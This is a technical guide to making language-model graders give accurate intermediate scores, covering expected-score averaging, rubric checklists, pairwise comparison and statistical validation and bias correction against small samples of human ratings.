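Averaging over the score distribution helped in every row of the results. It helped more when the grader did not reason first, because reasoning narrows the distribution and leaves less to average. Dropping the reasoning raised the accuracy of expected scores on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points across the four graders, but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o did slightly better with reasoning. There is therefore little reason to drop reasoning just to widen the distribution when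 using a strong model to grade answers to a difficult technical question.

The advantage of expected scores over most probable scores comes almost entirely from breaking ties. On pairs where the most probable scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. Rounding the expected score to a whole number lost most of the gain, leaving GPT-4o at 85.2 on RewardBench, so it is better to keep the decimals.

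Using the expected score instead of the most probable one separated close answers well but hardly brought the ratings nearer to people's. Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's scores with several human ratings of each of 1,000 replies, on a scale from 0 to 4. For correctness, the average gap between GPT-4o and a human rater was 21.9% of the scale's width with the most probable score and 21.7% with the expected score. A measure that penalises large gaps more heavily fell slightly more, from 33.2% to 31.8%.

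*TrustJudge* has the grader score answers on a 100-point scale, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result to a five-point scale. This keeps information that is lost when only the most probable score is used. The method reduced how often scores conflicted with the same model's direct comparisons between answers, from 23.3% to 14.9% with Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% with GPT-4o. G-Eval-style averaging by itself lowered the rates to 15.8% and 23.2%, so the rest of the method lowered them by less than one more percentage point.

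Two tied scores also count as a conflict if the direct comparison has a winner, so almost any fractional score will lower the conflict rate. Accuracy changed much less. On a five-point scale, the *TrustJudge* score was closer than the ordinary score to a human-reviewed score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

The formula also needs checking before anyone copies the method, because the printed version applies the softmax function to the probabilities themselves. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each input and divides by the sum of these powers, so on a five-point scale, a 5 given with 100% probability would become about 3.5. The accompanying text describes applying softmax to logits, the raw values from which a model calculates its probabilities, which avoids the problem.

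### Repeated runs when probabilities are hidden

When token probabilities aren't available, the evaluator can average the scores from repeated runs instead, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of runs. The original hash-table answer needs about 20 runs to bring the typical error down to 0.4 points, while an answer whose score barely varies between runs needs far fewer. An evaluator can therefore save money by grading every answer three times and adding runs only where the scores differ.

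Averaging removes random variation but not a bias that every run shares. Using several models helps only if their biases differ. In a comparison of five graders with clinicians, pooling the graders' judgements improved agreement only a little (*AI Consilium*, 2026).

### When an average of 3 means doubt

Suppose a respondent gives all four elements of the hash-table answer and adds that a programmer who knows every key in advance can rule out collisions. The addition is true, but a grader that isn't sure of this might give the answer a 5 in half of its runs and a 1 in the other half. The average is 3, a score no competent examiner would give. It reflects the grader's doubt about one statement, not an answer that is half right.

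Wang and colleagues measured how often score distributions have several peaks. For each distribution, they calculated the smallest amount of probability that would need to be added to leave a single peak, divided by the total after the addition. A distribution with one peak scores 0. The invented distribution for the original hash-table answer (0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40) needs another 0.60 to fill the dip in the middle, so it scores 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.375.

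On the nine-point scale, the measure averaged about 0.01 for GPT-4o without reasoning and 0 with it, and never averaged more than 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, so strongly split distributions were rare in these tests. But the figures with reasoning come from a single explanation per reply, and a grader can still reach opposite conclusions in different runs. On a 99-point scale, the measure rose to between 0.36 and 0.44, largely because the models tended to give multiples of five, which produced peaks in the distributions. The measure is therefore more informative on a short scale.

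An evaluator should keep the spread of an answer's scores along with their average, and have a person read the answers with a wide spread. The spread gives some indication of how hard an answer is to rate. In the comparison with human ratings from 0 to 4, the spread of GPT-4o's correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the spread of the human raters' scores.

Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the expected score when the distribution extends far below it, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0 to 88.4. This adjustment would lower the original hash-table answer's score from 3.3 to 2.0, which happens to match the score from the rubric with the cap. It would also lower the corrected answer's score from 4.3 to 3.5, only because the grader was somewhat unsure of it.

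### Ratings from inside the model

An evaluator can take several signals from a model, including the probabilities of the score digits. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares three such signals with ordinary written ratings.

The researchers first showed that written ratings varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale. Twelve graders rated replies to 5,000 prompts ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7 and without reference answers. Even the most consistent models gave their own most common score in only 70% to 80% of runs, and some did so in only 40% to 50%. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B gave an average of between 7 and 8 even to the replies that GPT-4 had judged worse. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the better reply higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both replies the same score in another 42.5%.

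They then tested these alternatives:

- the expected score on a ten-point scale
- the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the reply is good
- a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict quality from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the point where the rating would appear

The table shows average results for four graders. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better reply scored higher, and correlation is with the ratings that people or GPT-4 gave to single replies.

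| Grader | Written rating: accuracy | Written rating: correlation | Expected score: accuracy | Expected score: correlation | "Yes" probability: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

For three of the graders, expected scores were better at choosing between replies but no better at matching ratings of single replies. For Qwen3 14B, they were much worse at both. An evaluator should therefore test expected scores on the particular model before relying on them.

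The "yes" probability is a poor way to recover intermediate ratings, because most of its values lay close to 0 or 1. It measures the model's confidence that an answer is good, not how good the answer is. A grader could assign a 99% probability to the hash-table answer being unacceptable, even though three of its four elements are correct.

Probes recovered information missing from Qwen3 14B's probabilities, raising its accuracy from 0.64 to 0.78. But the training labels marked each reply only as better or worse, and the researchers suspect that this pushed the probes' outputs towards the extremes too. Probes also did worse on long answers. On 1,059 pairs of these, Phi-4's probes reached an accuracy of 0.66 to 0.67, compared with 0.76 for its written ratings.

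A probe needs labelled answers for training and access to the model's internal activations, so it can't be used with commercial models available only through an interface. For long technical answers, these results don't justify the effort.

### Checking a list of items

List-of-items grading produces intermediate ratings without asking the model for one, because a program converts the separate verdicts into a score:

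score = 1 + 4 × (points earned − penalties) / maximum points, with a minimum of 1

The hash-table answer contains three of the four elements, so it scores 1 + 4 × 3/4 = 4. Weights and penalties can change that considerably:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal elements | 1 + 4 × 3/4 | 4 |
| Element on collisions counts double | 1 + 4 × 3/5 | 3.4 |
| Equal elements, false claim costs 1 point | 1 + 4 × (3 − 1)/4 | 3 |
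| Equal elements, false claim costs 2 points | 1 + 4 × (3 − 2)/4 | 2 |
| Collisions count double, false claim costs 2 points | 1 + 4 × (3 − 2)/5 | 1.8 |

If one examiner gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, each could write a list of criteria that produces their own mark. Someone has to choose which criteria to use before grading starts, and the same criteria then apply to every answer, though this doesn't show which examiner is right.

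The total still doesn't show whether an answer lost marks for mistakes or for omissions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system that keeps additions and deductions separate so the evaluator can tell the two apart.

#### HealthBench and LexRubric

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a large example of this method. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each one. The rubrics have 48,562 yes-or-no items in total. Each item is worth a set number of points, and items that describe errors or dangerous advice have negative points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the items it meets, divided by the maximum possible points.

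GPT-4.1 does the grading in HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *ResearchRubrics* cites a macro F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench, where guessing would give about 0.5 if both verdicts were equally common. Physicians often disagree about such items too. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians judge the same replies. The physicians' kappa was only 0.51 on the 911 items they shared. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a GPT-5.1 grader reached a macro F1 of 0.779 with one group of physicians and 0.738 with another.

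*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 649 questions on Chinese law, with an average of 19 items per question, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Its rules for writing items are useful for any technical subject. Each item should test one requirement, have a yes-or-no answer, make sense on its own and not repeat what another item tests. Three legal experts checked the grader, Qwen3.6-27B, on six models' replies to 50 questions. The grader agreed with the experts on 79.4% of items on average, with a kappa of 0.589.

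Verdicts on single items can be highly repeatable. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged each item eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the items. That is higher than the 70% to 80% for the steadiest whole ratings described above, although the models and tasks were different.

#### Wrong verdicts pull scores to the middle

When a program adds up the verdicts on individual items, the grader's mistakes partly cancel but also shift the total. Suppose a grader gets one verdict in five wrong, as LexRubric's agreement figure would imply if the experts were always right, and is as likely to reject a met item as to accept an unmet one. On average, an answer that meets every item gets credit for 80% of them and scores 4.2, while an answer that meets none scores 1.8. If the errors are independent, scores vary randomly around these averages by about 0.8 points with four items and 0.4 with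 nineteen. A longer list reduces this scatter but not the shift. Some of this method's intermediate ratings can therefore result from grading errors.

The problem of extreme scores recurs on a smaller scale in items that allow partial credit. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), psychologists and a model scored 1,080 items from 0 to 2 and agreed exactly on 91.8%. When they disagreed, the psychologist most often gave a 1 and the model a 2. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the model graders were instead stricter than experts about whether a research plan met an item, and the researchers think the two groups treated partly met items differently. Splitting such an item into two yes-or-no items removes the need to decide on partial credit.

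#### Items that depend on each other

A respondent who says that collisions are impossible loses marks twice for one mistake, first for missing the element on collisions and again through the penalty. The examiner may want this, since denying a fact is worse than leaving it out, but the size of the penalty should take into account the marks already lost for the missed element.

Overlap between items is hard to avoid even with a rule against it. In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, three creditors have claims on the same car. The reply earned 8 points for putting the repairer's claim first, 8 for putting the registered mortgage ahead of a later pledge, and 10 for stating the complete order. All 26 points depend on the same ranking, so a reply that got it wrong would probably lose most of them. If every item were met or missed together, list-of-items grading would give only ones and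 fives.

The grader's verdicts may also be correlated if it judges every item in one call, because a first impression of the answer could affect them all. Separate calls reduce that risk. *Prosa* (2026) uses a single call, which costs less because the program sends the conversation only once.

#### Errors that no item covers

A respondent could include all four elements and add that a hash table keeps its entries in alphabetical order. This is false, but no rubric item covers it, so the answer scores 5. Hisada and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rubrics can miss unanticipated errors. The evaluator can add a general item for "any other false statement about hash tables", but the grader then has to rely on its own knowledge to apply it, because the reference answer doesn't specify what to look for.

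Rubric items can be wrong for the setting. If a translator had changed only the drug's name in one HealthBench item about a cough syrup, the item would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. When Hisada and colleagues compared the adapted rubrics with machine translations, verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified items, compared with 7.3% from repeat grading alone. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same, so these changes would be hard to detect from the ranking alone.

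Large penalties can also crowd scores at the bottom. HealthBench raises any negative overall score to 0. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports that almost every method based on small open models scored exactly 0 on HealthBench's hardest questions, so the researchers had to use another measure to tell the methods apart.

#### The cost of writing items

The main cost is expert time. Chen and colleagues paid about $154,000 for reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions, or about $177 each, and not all of those questions made the final set. A model can write a first draft for experts to review. In Hisada and colleagues' study, specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of items and rewrote 4.4% from scratch, although the model was adapting items that physicians had already written.

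Rubrics that a model writes without such a starting point may emphasise different things. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how clinicians' rubrics and model-written rubrics ranked the same clinical notes. In the first four experiments, the median rank correlation was 0.47 to 0.57 between clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between clinicians and the model. In three later experiments, agreement between clinicians and the model was at least as high as agreement between clinicians, partly because the latter had fallen.

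Using separate checks takes more resources but doesn't guarantee better scores. The RAND comparison found that a single rubric often did better. Separate checks are most useful when experts can name the required elements in advance, as they can for hash tables.

### Concrete levels and graded examples

An evaluator who wants to keep a single five-point score can replace descriptions such as "partly right" with statements of what an answer must contain. For the hash-table question, a 3 could require two correct elements and no false claim about when lookup is slow. The prompt can then include an answer that an examiner has already marked:

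> The hash function turns the key into a bucket number, so the program looks in only one bucket. The buckets stay short while the table isn't too full.
>
> Score: 3. Two elements are correct. The answer doesn't mention collisions or enlarging the table.

Examples of answers rated 2, 3 and 4 matter most, because the ends of the scale are easier to understand without examples. The original hash-table answer would make a good example of a 2, because it shows how much one false claim lowers the rating.

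Clearer rubric wording makes graders agree more with each other, but not necessarily with human raters. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model split the rubrics of three datasets into 75 smaller criteria, and a panel of graders judged practice items against each one. The procedure used their verdicts to choose which clauses to clarify and to supply examples. Agreement among the graders rose, but their agreement with human raters did not. A vague rubric can be read in several ways, and because the process used no human ratings, the editing model had no information about which reading the human raters had in mind. The examples therefore need human ratings, preferably with reasons.

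The evidence on whether marked examples help is mixed. In the clock-drawing study, they helped GPT-5 much more on the best drawings than on the worst. Drawings are very different from technical explanations, and neither result concerns the middle of the scale.

An expert needs perhaps a few hours per question to prepare the examples, and every call requires a longer prompt. This remedy can fail if the examples are too similar. If all the examples marked 3 are short, for instance, the grader may give other short answers a 3. Two examples for each middle level, one that omits something and one that contains a mistake, would make this less likely. The examples also shouldn't come from the answers that the evaluator later uses to test the grader.

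### Comparing answers in pairs

A grader that gives two answers the same score may still be able to pick the better one. To turn such choices into ratings, the evaluator can use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer a strength *s* and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results. The strengths have no fixed zero, so the evaluator needs a few answers with known marks to convert them to the five-point scale. Suppose the hash-table answer beats an answer marked 2 in 80% of comparisons and beats an answer marked 4 in 20%. The model places it 1.39 units above the answer marked 2 and 1.39 below the answer marked 4, halfway between them, so it gets a 3.

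GPT-4o, the strongest grader that Wang and colleagues tested, did better when it compared two replies directly. Without reasoning, it picked the better reply in 90.5% of RewardBench pairs this way, compared with 88.0% when it scored the replies separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, reaching 79.3% compared with at most 74.2% when it compared the replies directly.

Graders also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the evaluator has to present each pair in both orders and combine the results. Adding the two sets of probabilities before choosing a winner works better, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when the model could choose either answer or a tie.

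A grader's choices can also contradict each other. It may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C, or call A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. In *TrustJudge*, GPT-4o made at least one of these errors in 11.7% of groups of four answers. Combining the probabilities from both orders reduced this to 2.8% and raised agreement with the human-reviewed preferences from 78.7% to 81.5%.

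These experiments tested choices between answers but didn't fit a scale and compare it with human marks, so they don't show that the fitted ratings would be accurate. If the evaluator sets the weakest answer to 1 and the strongest to 5, a set of uniformly good answers will spread across the whole scale. If every good answer beats every bad one each time, the best-fitting gap between the two groups is infinite, and the program can't give a usable rating without an added assumption.

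Comparing 100 answers with each other takes 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. Comparing each answer only with five marked answers, one for each level, takes 1,000 calls. That is still ten times as many as scoring each answer once, so comparison makes most sense when small differences in quality matter.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Averaging can't fix a vague rubric. Suppose the rubric doesn't specify how to treat the false claim about collisions. In half of its runs, a grader counts the correct elements and gives a 4, and in the other half it treats the claim as decisive and gives a 2. The average is 3, which neither reading of the rubric supports. More runs will only estimate that 3 more precisely, so the evaluator has to choose a reading.

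| Likely cause of the extreme ratings | What to try | What will not help |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator records only the most probable score | Expected score, with its spread | Rewriting a rubric that already works |
| Different explanations lead to different scores | Average of repeated runs | Probabilities after one explanation |
| The middle levels have no clear meaning | Concrete levels, human-marked examples or a list of items | Averaging |
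| One error settles the score | A stated penalty or cap | A list that only adds points |
| The grader rewards resemblance to the reference | Items that accept any correct wording or method | More runs with the same prompt |
| The answers really are right or wrong | No change | Any method that forces scores apart |

In the Linux examination, the instructors gave most answers zero or full marks, so it belongs in the last row. A remedy that moved those marks towards the middle would make the ratings look more nuanced but would reduce their accuracy. An evaluator can check for this by using the new method to grade some complete, correct answers and some blank ones. The complete answers should still get about 5 and the blank ones about 1. If they get 4.2 and 1.8, the method is producing intermediate ratings that the answers don't deserve.

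## Checking and correcting a grader with a small human sample

After choosing a prompt and a scoring method, an evaluator still needs to check whether the scores are right for the answers being graded. This requires human ratings, but often only a hundred or so, and the same ratings can also correct the grader's average score.

### Choosing the answers and the raters

Suppose several language models write 1,000 answers to questions about data structures. The grader gives 725 of them a 5 and the other 275 a 1, so its average is 3.9. The evaluator can pay for human ratings of 100 answers. A random sample of 100 may include few middling answers, which this grader necessarily misgrades. The evaluator can't use the grader's scores to find more of them, because it gave no answer a 3.

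Repeated runs help to find middling answers. Suppose the evaluator runs the grader three times on every answer and keeps the first score. All three runs give a 5 to 600 answers and a 1 to 200, and they disagree about the other 200. This last group probably contains many of the middling answers, so the evaluator samples 50 answers from it and 25 from each of the other two. The sample includes answers on which the runs agree because a grader can make the same mistake every time. If the grader uses all five levels, the sample should include answers from each. Within each group, the evaluator should choose answers at random and include some from every answering model, since a grader may misjudge only one model's answers.

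At least two people who know the subject should rate each answer independently. They shouldn't see the name of the model that wrote the answer or the grader's score, because a rater who sees a 5 may give a rating closer to 5 and make the grader look better than it is.

The sample also has to stay separate from the answers used to write the prompt. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns that even glancing at the disagreements and adjusting the prompt's wording counts as tuning. The prompt then fits those answers better than new ones, and the evaluator underestimates the grader's error. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated answers for each system under comparison.

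A validation applies only to the grader, prompt and answering models tested. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared several models as graders of essays, including some from a Brazilian examination marked from 0 to 1000. On average, one model gave scores 30 points higher than the human raters did, and another gave scores 189 points lower, but every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing the lenient model with the harsh one would lower the average score by 219 points and hardly change the correlation.

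A small change to the grader's prompt can shift its scores enough to require a new human sample. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the prompt included example answers marked as accepted or rejected. When most of the examples were accepted, the measured accuracy on one set of questions rose by 26.8 points, although the answers being graded were the same. A new sample is also needed when the answering models change, because better models may make subtler mistakes.

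### Reweighting after oversampling

The 100 answers no longer represent the full set, because half of them come from a group that makes up only a fifth of it. The evaluator corrects for this by weighting each group's average by its true share:

overall average = Σ (group's share of all answers × average in the group)

The table adds invented human ratings to the example.

| Grader's three runs | Share of all answers | Answers in the sample | Human average | Grader's average | Grader minus human |
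|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gave 1 | 20% | 25 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Disagreed | 20% | 50 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| All gave 5 | 60% | 25 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

The plain average of the 100 human ratings is 3.0, and the grader's scores seem to be only 0.2 points too high on average. With the right weights, the human average is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 4.3 = 3.5, and the grader's scores are 0.4 points too high.

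To weight each sampled answer, the evaluator divides its group's share of the full set by that group's share of the sample. An answer that every run scored 5 gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4, and an answer on which the runs disagreed gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. One careless human rating in the first group therefore moves the overall average six times as far as one in the second. The evaluator also applies the weights when calculating the error on answers that humans scored 3, because one that every run scored 5 represents six times as many answers in the full set as one on which the runs disagreed.

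### The Alternative Annotator Test

Even with representative figures, an evaluator needs some rule for deciding whether the grader is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that compares the grader with individual human raters. At least three people rate the same answers, and 50 to 100 answers are usually enough. The test then has five steps:

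1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each answer, measure how far the grader's score is from the scores of the remaining raters, and how far the left-out rater's score is from them. For numerical scores, the distance is the square root of the average squared gap.
3. Calculate *w*(grader), the share of answers on which the grader is at least as close as the left-out rater, and *w*(human), the share on which the rater is at least as close as the grader. A tie counts towards both.
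4. Test whether *w*(grader) is significantly greater than *w*(human) − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the lower cost of the model.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a stricter significance threshold because there are several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three examiners give the hash-table answer a 2, a 3 and a 4, and the grader gives it a 3. Without the examiner who gave a 4, the remaining scores are 2 and 3. The grader's distance from them is √[(1² + 0²)/2] = 0.7 and the omitted examiner's is √[(2² + 1²)/2] = 1.6, so the grader is closer.

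Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. If *d* is *w*(human) − *w*(grader), *s* the standard deviation of the answer-by-answer differences behind it and *n* the number of answers, the test statistic is:

*t* = (*d* − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*)

A grader can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Suppose the grader is at least as close on 75 of 100 answers and the examiner on 80. Then *d* is 0.05, *s* is 0.67, and an allowance of 0.2 gives *t* = −2.2, which is significant at the usual 5% level before the adjustment for several tests. With an allowance of 0.1, *t* is −0.7 and the grader does not win the comparison.

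Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, with tasks ranging from rating summaries and restaurant reviews to describing skin lesions. They used six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which is current. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on each of eight datasets. No model passed on the other two, which were comparisons of chatbot conversations and summaries scored from 1 to 5. Adding four marked examples to the prompt let two models pass on the summaries. None of the ten tasks involved marking technical explanations.

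#### How a grader with extreme scores can pass

The grader that uses only 1 and 5 can pass this test. Suppose three examiners agree on every answer in Case A, with its 45 ones, 10 threes and 45 fives. The grader ties with each examiner on 90 answers and loses on the 10 threes, so *w*(grader) is 0.9, *w*(human) is 1 and *s* is 0.3. With the allowance for experts, *t* is −3.3, so the grader wins against all three examiners even though it misgrades all 10 threes by two points.

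Calderon and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own data. On one quality of the summaries, 89% of the majority ratings were 5, so a grader that always answered 5 would pass. They correct for this by weighting each answer by the inverse of how common its majority rating is. In Case A, this weighting makes the three levels count equally, *d* rises to 0.33, and the grader fails.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the raters are right, because the test only measures how closely the model agrees with them. Weak raters are easier to match than good ones, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the raters were and how well they agreed with each other.

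A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), no longer requires the same people to rate every answer. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per answer, replaces one with the grader's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The grader passes if the evidence rules out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and can rise to at most 0.44, so the evidence must rule out an alpha below 0.56.

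Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them recent, on up to 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard reasoning prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. About 100 answers were often enough. On one image dataset with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

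The allowance in this version grows as the human raters disagree more. In simulations, a grader that answered at random could pass the test when the human alpha was below about 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Separating the grader from the model and the length

A pass or a fail doesn't explain why a grader disagrees with people. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, use a regression to separate the possible reasons. They treat each score as a sign of an underlying value *φ* on a continuous scale:

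*φ* = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the answering model + effect of length × length

A program estimates all the effects together, with the uncertainty of each. An evaluator can then see, for instance, whether one chatbot still scores higher than another after allowing for a harsh grader and longer answers. Adding a term for each pair of grader and answering model shows whether a grader favours models from its own family.

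Longer answers may deserve their higher scores, so the evaluator has to estimate the effect of length separately for humans and for the grader, then compare the two. Dubois and colleagues give an example of this with pairwise choices, and the same length term works for single scores.

The regression can also separate the causes of low agreement. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between human and model graders was below zero. Removing each grader's constant harshness or leniency raised it substantially, so most of the disagreement came from those constant differences and not from different opinions about particular answers. All the data in the paper are simulated, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure any real grader.

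A constant offset is also too simple for many graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports an exploratory analysis in which a model's harshness varied with essay quality.

### Letting graders differ in their cut-offs

To get from *φ* to a score, the regression uses cut-offs *c*(1) to *c*(4) between the five levels:

ln[*P*(score ≤ *k*) / *P*(score > *k*)] = *c*(*k*) − *φ*

The cut-offs can be unevenly spaced. In one ten-point example by Dubois and colleagues, the widest gap between neighbouring cut-offs is about three times the narrowest, so one extra point means a much bigger improvement in some parts of the scale than in others.

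*Skewed Score* uses the same cut-offs for all graders, and a harsh grader differs from a lenient one only by a shift in *φ*. A shift can't describe a grader that avoids middle scores. That requires separate cut-offs for each grader, which also capture harshness and make the shift unnecessary. The table shows the probabilities for a middling answer with *φ* = 0.

| Grader | Cut-offs | *P*(1) | *P*(2) | *P*(3) | *P*(4) | *P*(5) |
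|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −2, −0.7, 0.7, 2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Harsh, same spacing | −1, 0.3, 1.7, 3 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Cut-offs close together | −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.45 |

When the cut-offs are close together, only a narrow range of *φ* leads to a 2, 3 or 4, so most answers get the lowest or highest score. Comparing the model's cut-offs with the human ones shows whether the grader is too harsh, has too narrow a range for the middle scores, or both.

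Researchers in educational testing have long used a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, which compares neighbouring levels:

ln[*P*(*k* + 1) / *P*(*k*)] = quality of the answer − severity of the rater − difficulty of the question − *τ*(*k*)

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this kind of model separately to ratings of summaries by humans and by language models, so the thresholds *τ*(*k*) can differ between the two groups. *Rating the Raters* (2026) notes that the order of the thresholds indicates whether the levels work as intended. The thresholds would be in ascending order for the human in the table, at about −0.6, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, but out of order for the grader with close cut-offs, at about 2.9, −0.7, 0.7 and −2.9. When thresholds are out of order, at least one level is never the most probable score, whatever the quality of the answer.

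These estimates need answers that people rated 2, 3 and 4. With only a handful of each, the program can't estimate the human cut-offs precisely, which is another reason to oversample middling answers.

### Correcting the average

An evaluator who mainly wants to know how good the answers are on average can keep a biased grader and subtract its bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For an average it amounts to an older technique from survey statistics:

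corrected average = grader's average on all the answers − average of (grader − human) on the human-rated answers

In the example, the grader averages 3.9 on 1,000 answers. If people rate a separate random sample of 100 answers from the same models and questions, and their ratings average 0.4 points below the grader's, the corrected average is 3.9 − 0.4 = 3.5.

The standard error has one part for each sample:

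standard error = √[(SD of grader's scores)² / *N* + (SD of differences)² / *n*]

Here *N* is the number of answers with only a grader's score, and *n* is the number with both a grader's score and a human rating. With *N* = 1000 and *n* = 100, if the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 and the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is √(1.8²/1000 + 1.0²/100) = 0.115. The 100 human ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 1.4, would give a standard error of 1.4/√100 = 0.14. To reach 0.115 without the grader, the evaluator would need about 148 human ratings.

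The 95% confidence interval for the corrected average is 3.27 to 3.73. The uncorrected scores would give a narrower interval, 3.79 to 4.01, which doesn't contain the corrected average of 3.5. Having the model grade more answers wouldn't help much. Even with unlimited grader scores, the standard error would only fall to 0.10, because the bias is estimated from just 100 human ratings.

In the example above, the interval is 82% as wide as it would be with human ratings alone, a reduction typical of harder cases. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports a group of tasks on which earlier versions of the method narrowed the interval to 91% or 93% of its human-only width, and a new version narrowed it to 85%.

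The correction works only if the human-rated answers come from the same population as the rest. If they come from easier questions, the evaluator subtracts the wrong bias. If the sample deliberately includes more middling answers, the evaluator needs to calculate a separate correction for each group of answers and weight it by the group's true share. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can also narrow the confidence interval when the grader is more accurate in some groups than in others.

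Comparing systems requires human ratings for each one. If a grader overrates one chatbot by 0.6 points and another by 0.2, subtracting the average error of 0.4 from both scores still leaves the difference between them wrong by 0.4 points.

A grader that agrees closely with human raters still needs correction. Arawjo simulated a biased grader comparing equally good systems. On ratings with a few ordered levels, the grader's scores were most likely to show a false difference when weighted kappa was about 0.80 to 0.90. A likely reason is that a consistent grader repeats its bias with little random variation, so the bias looks like a statistically significant result.

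### How extreme ratings reduce the gain

The correction reduces the number of human ratings needed only if the differences between the grader's ratings and the human ratings vary less than the human ratings do. Extreme ratings make these differences vary more, even when the errors cancel out in the average.

The two graders from Case B show the effect. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.8 and a weighted kappa of 0.80, and the examiner's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.41. The table assumes 1,000 grader scores and 100 human ratings.

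| Grader in Case B | SD of grader's scores | SD of differences | Standard error | Human ratings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only 1 and 5 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.126 | 125 |
| Off by one point | 1.41 | 0.89 | 0.100 | 200 |

With the off-by-one grader, 100 human ratings are worth 200. With the extreme grader, they are worth only 125.

A refinement recovers part of this loss by giving the grader less weight. The evaluator multiplies all the grader's scores by a number *λ* before applying the correction. Fisch and colleagues explain that the result stays unbiased for any fixed *λ*, and that a program can estimate the best value from the data. Arawjo gives a formula for what the human ratings are then worth:

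effective number of human ratings = *n* / [1 − *r*² × (1 − *n* / total number of answers)]

Here *r* is the correlation between the grader and the human ratings. In Case B, *r* is 0.85 for the extreme grader, which makes 100 human ratings worth about 290, compared with 240 for the other grader. The extreme grader does well because it exaggerates consistently. It almost always gives better answers higher scores, and a smaller *λ* shrinks the stretched scores.

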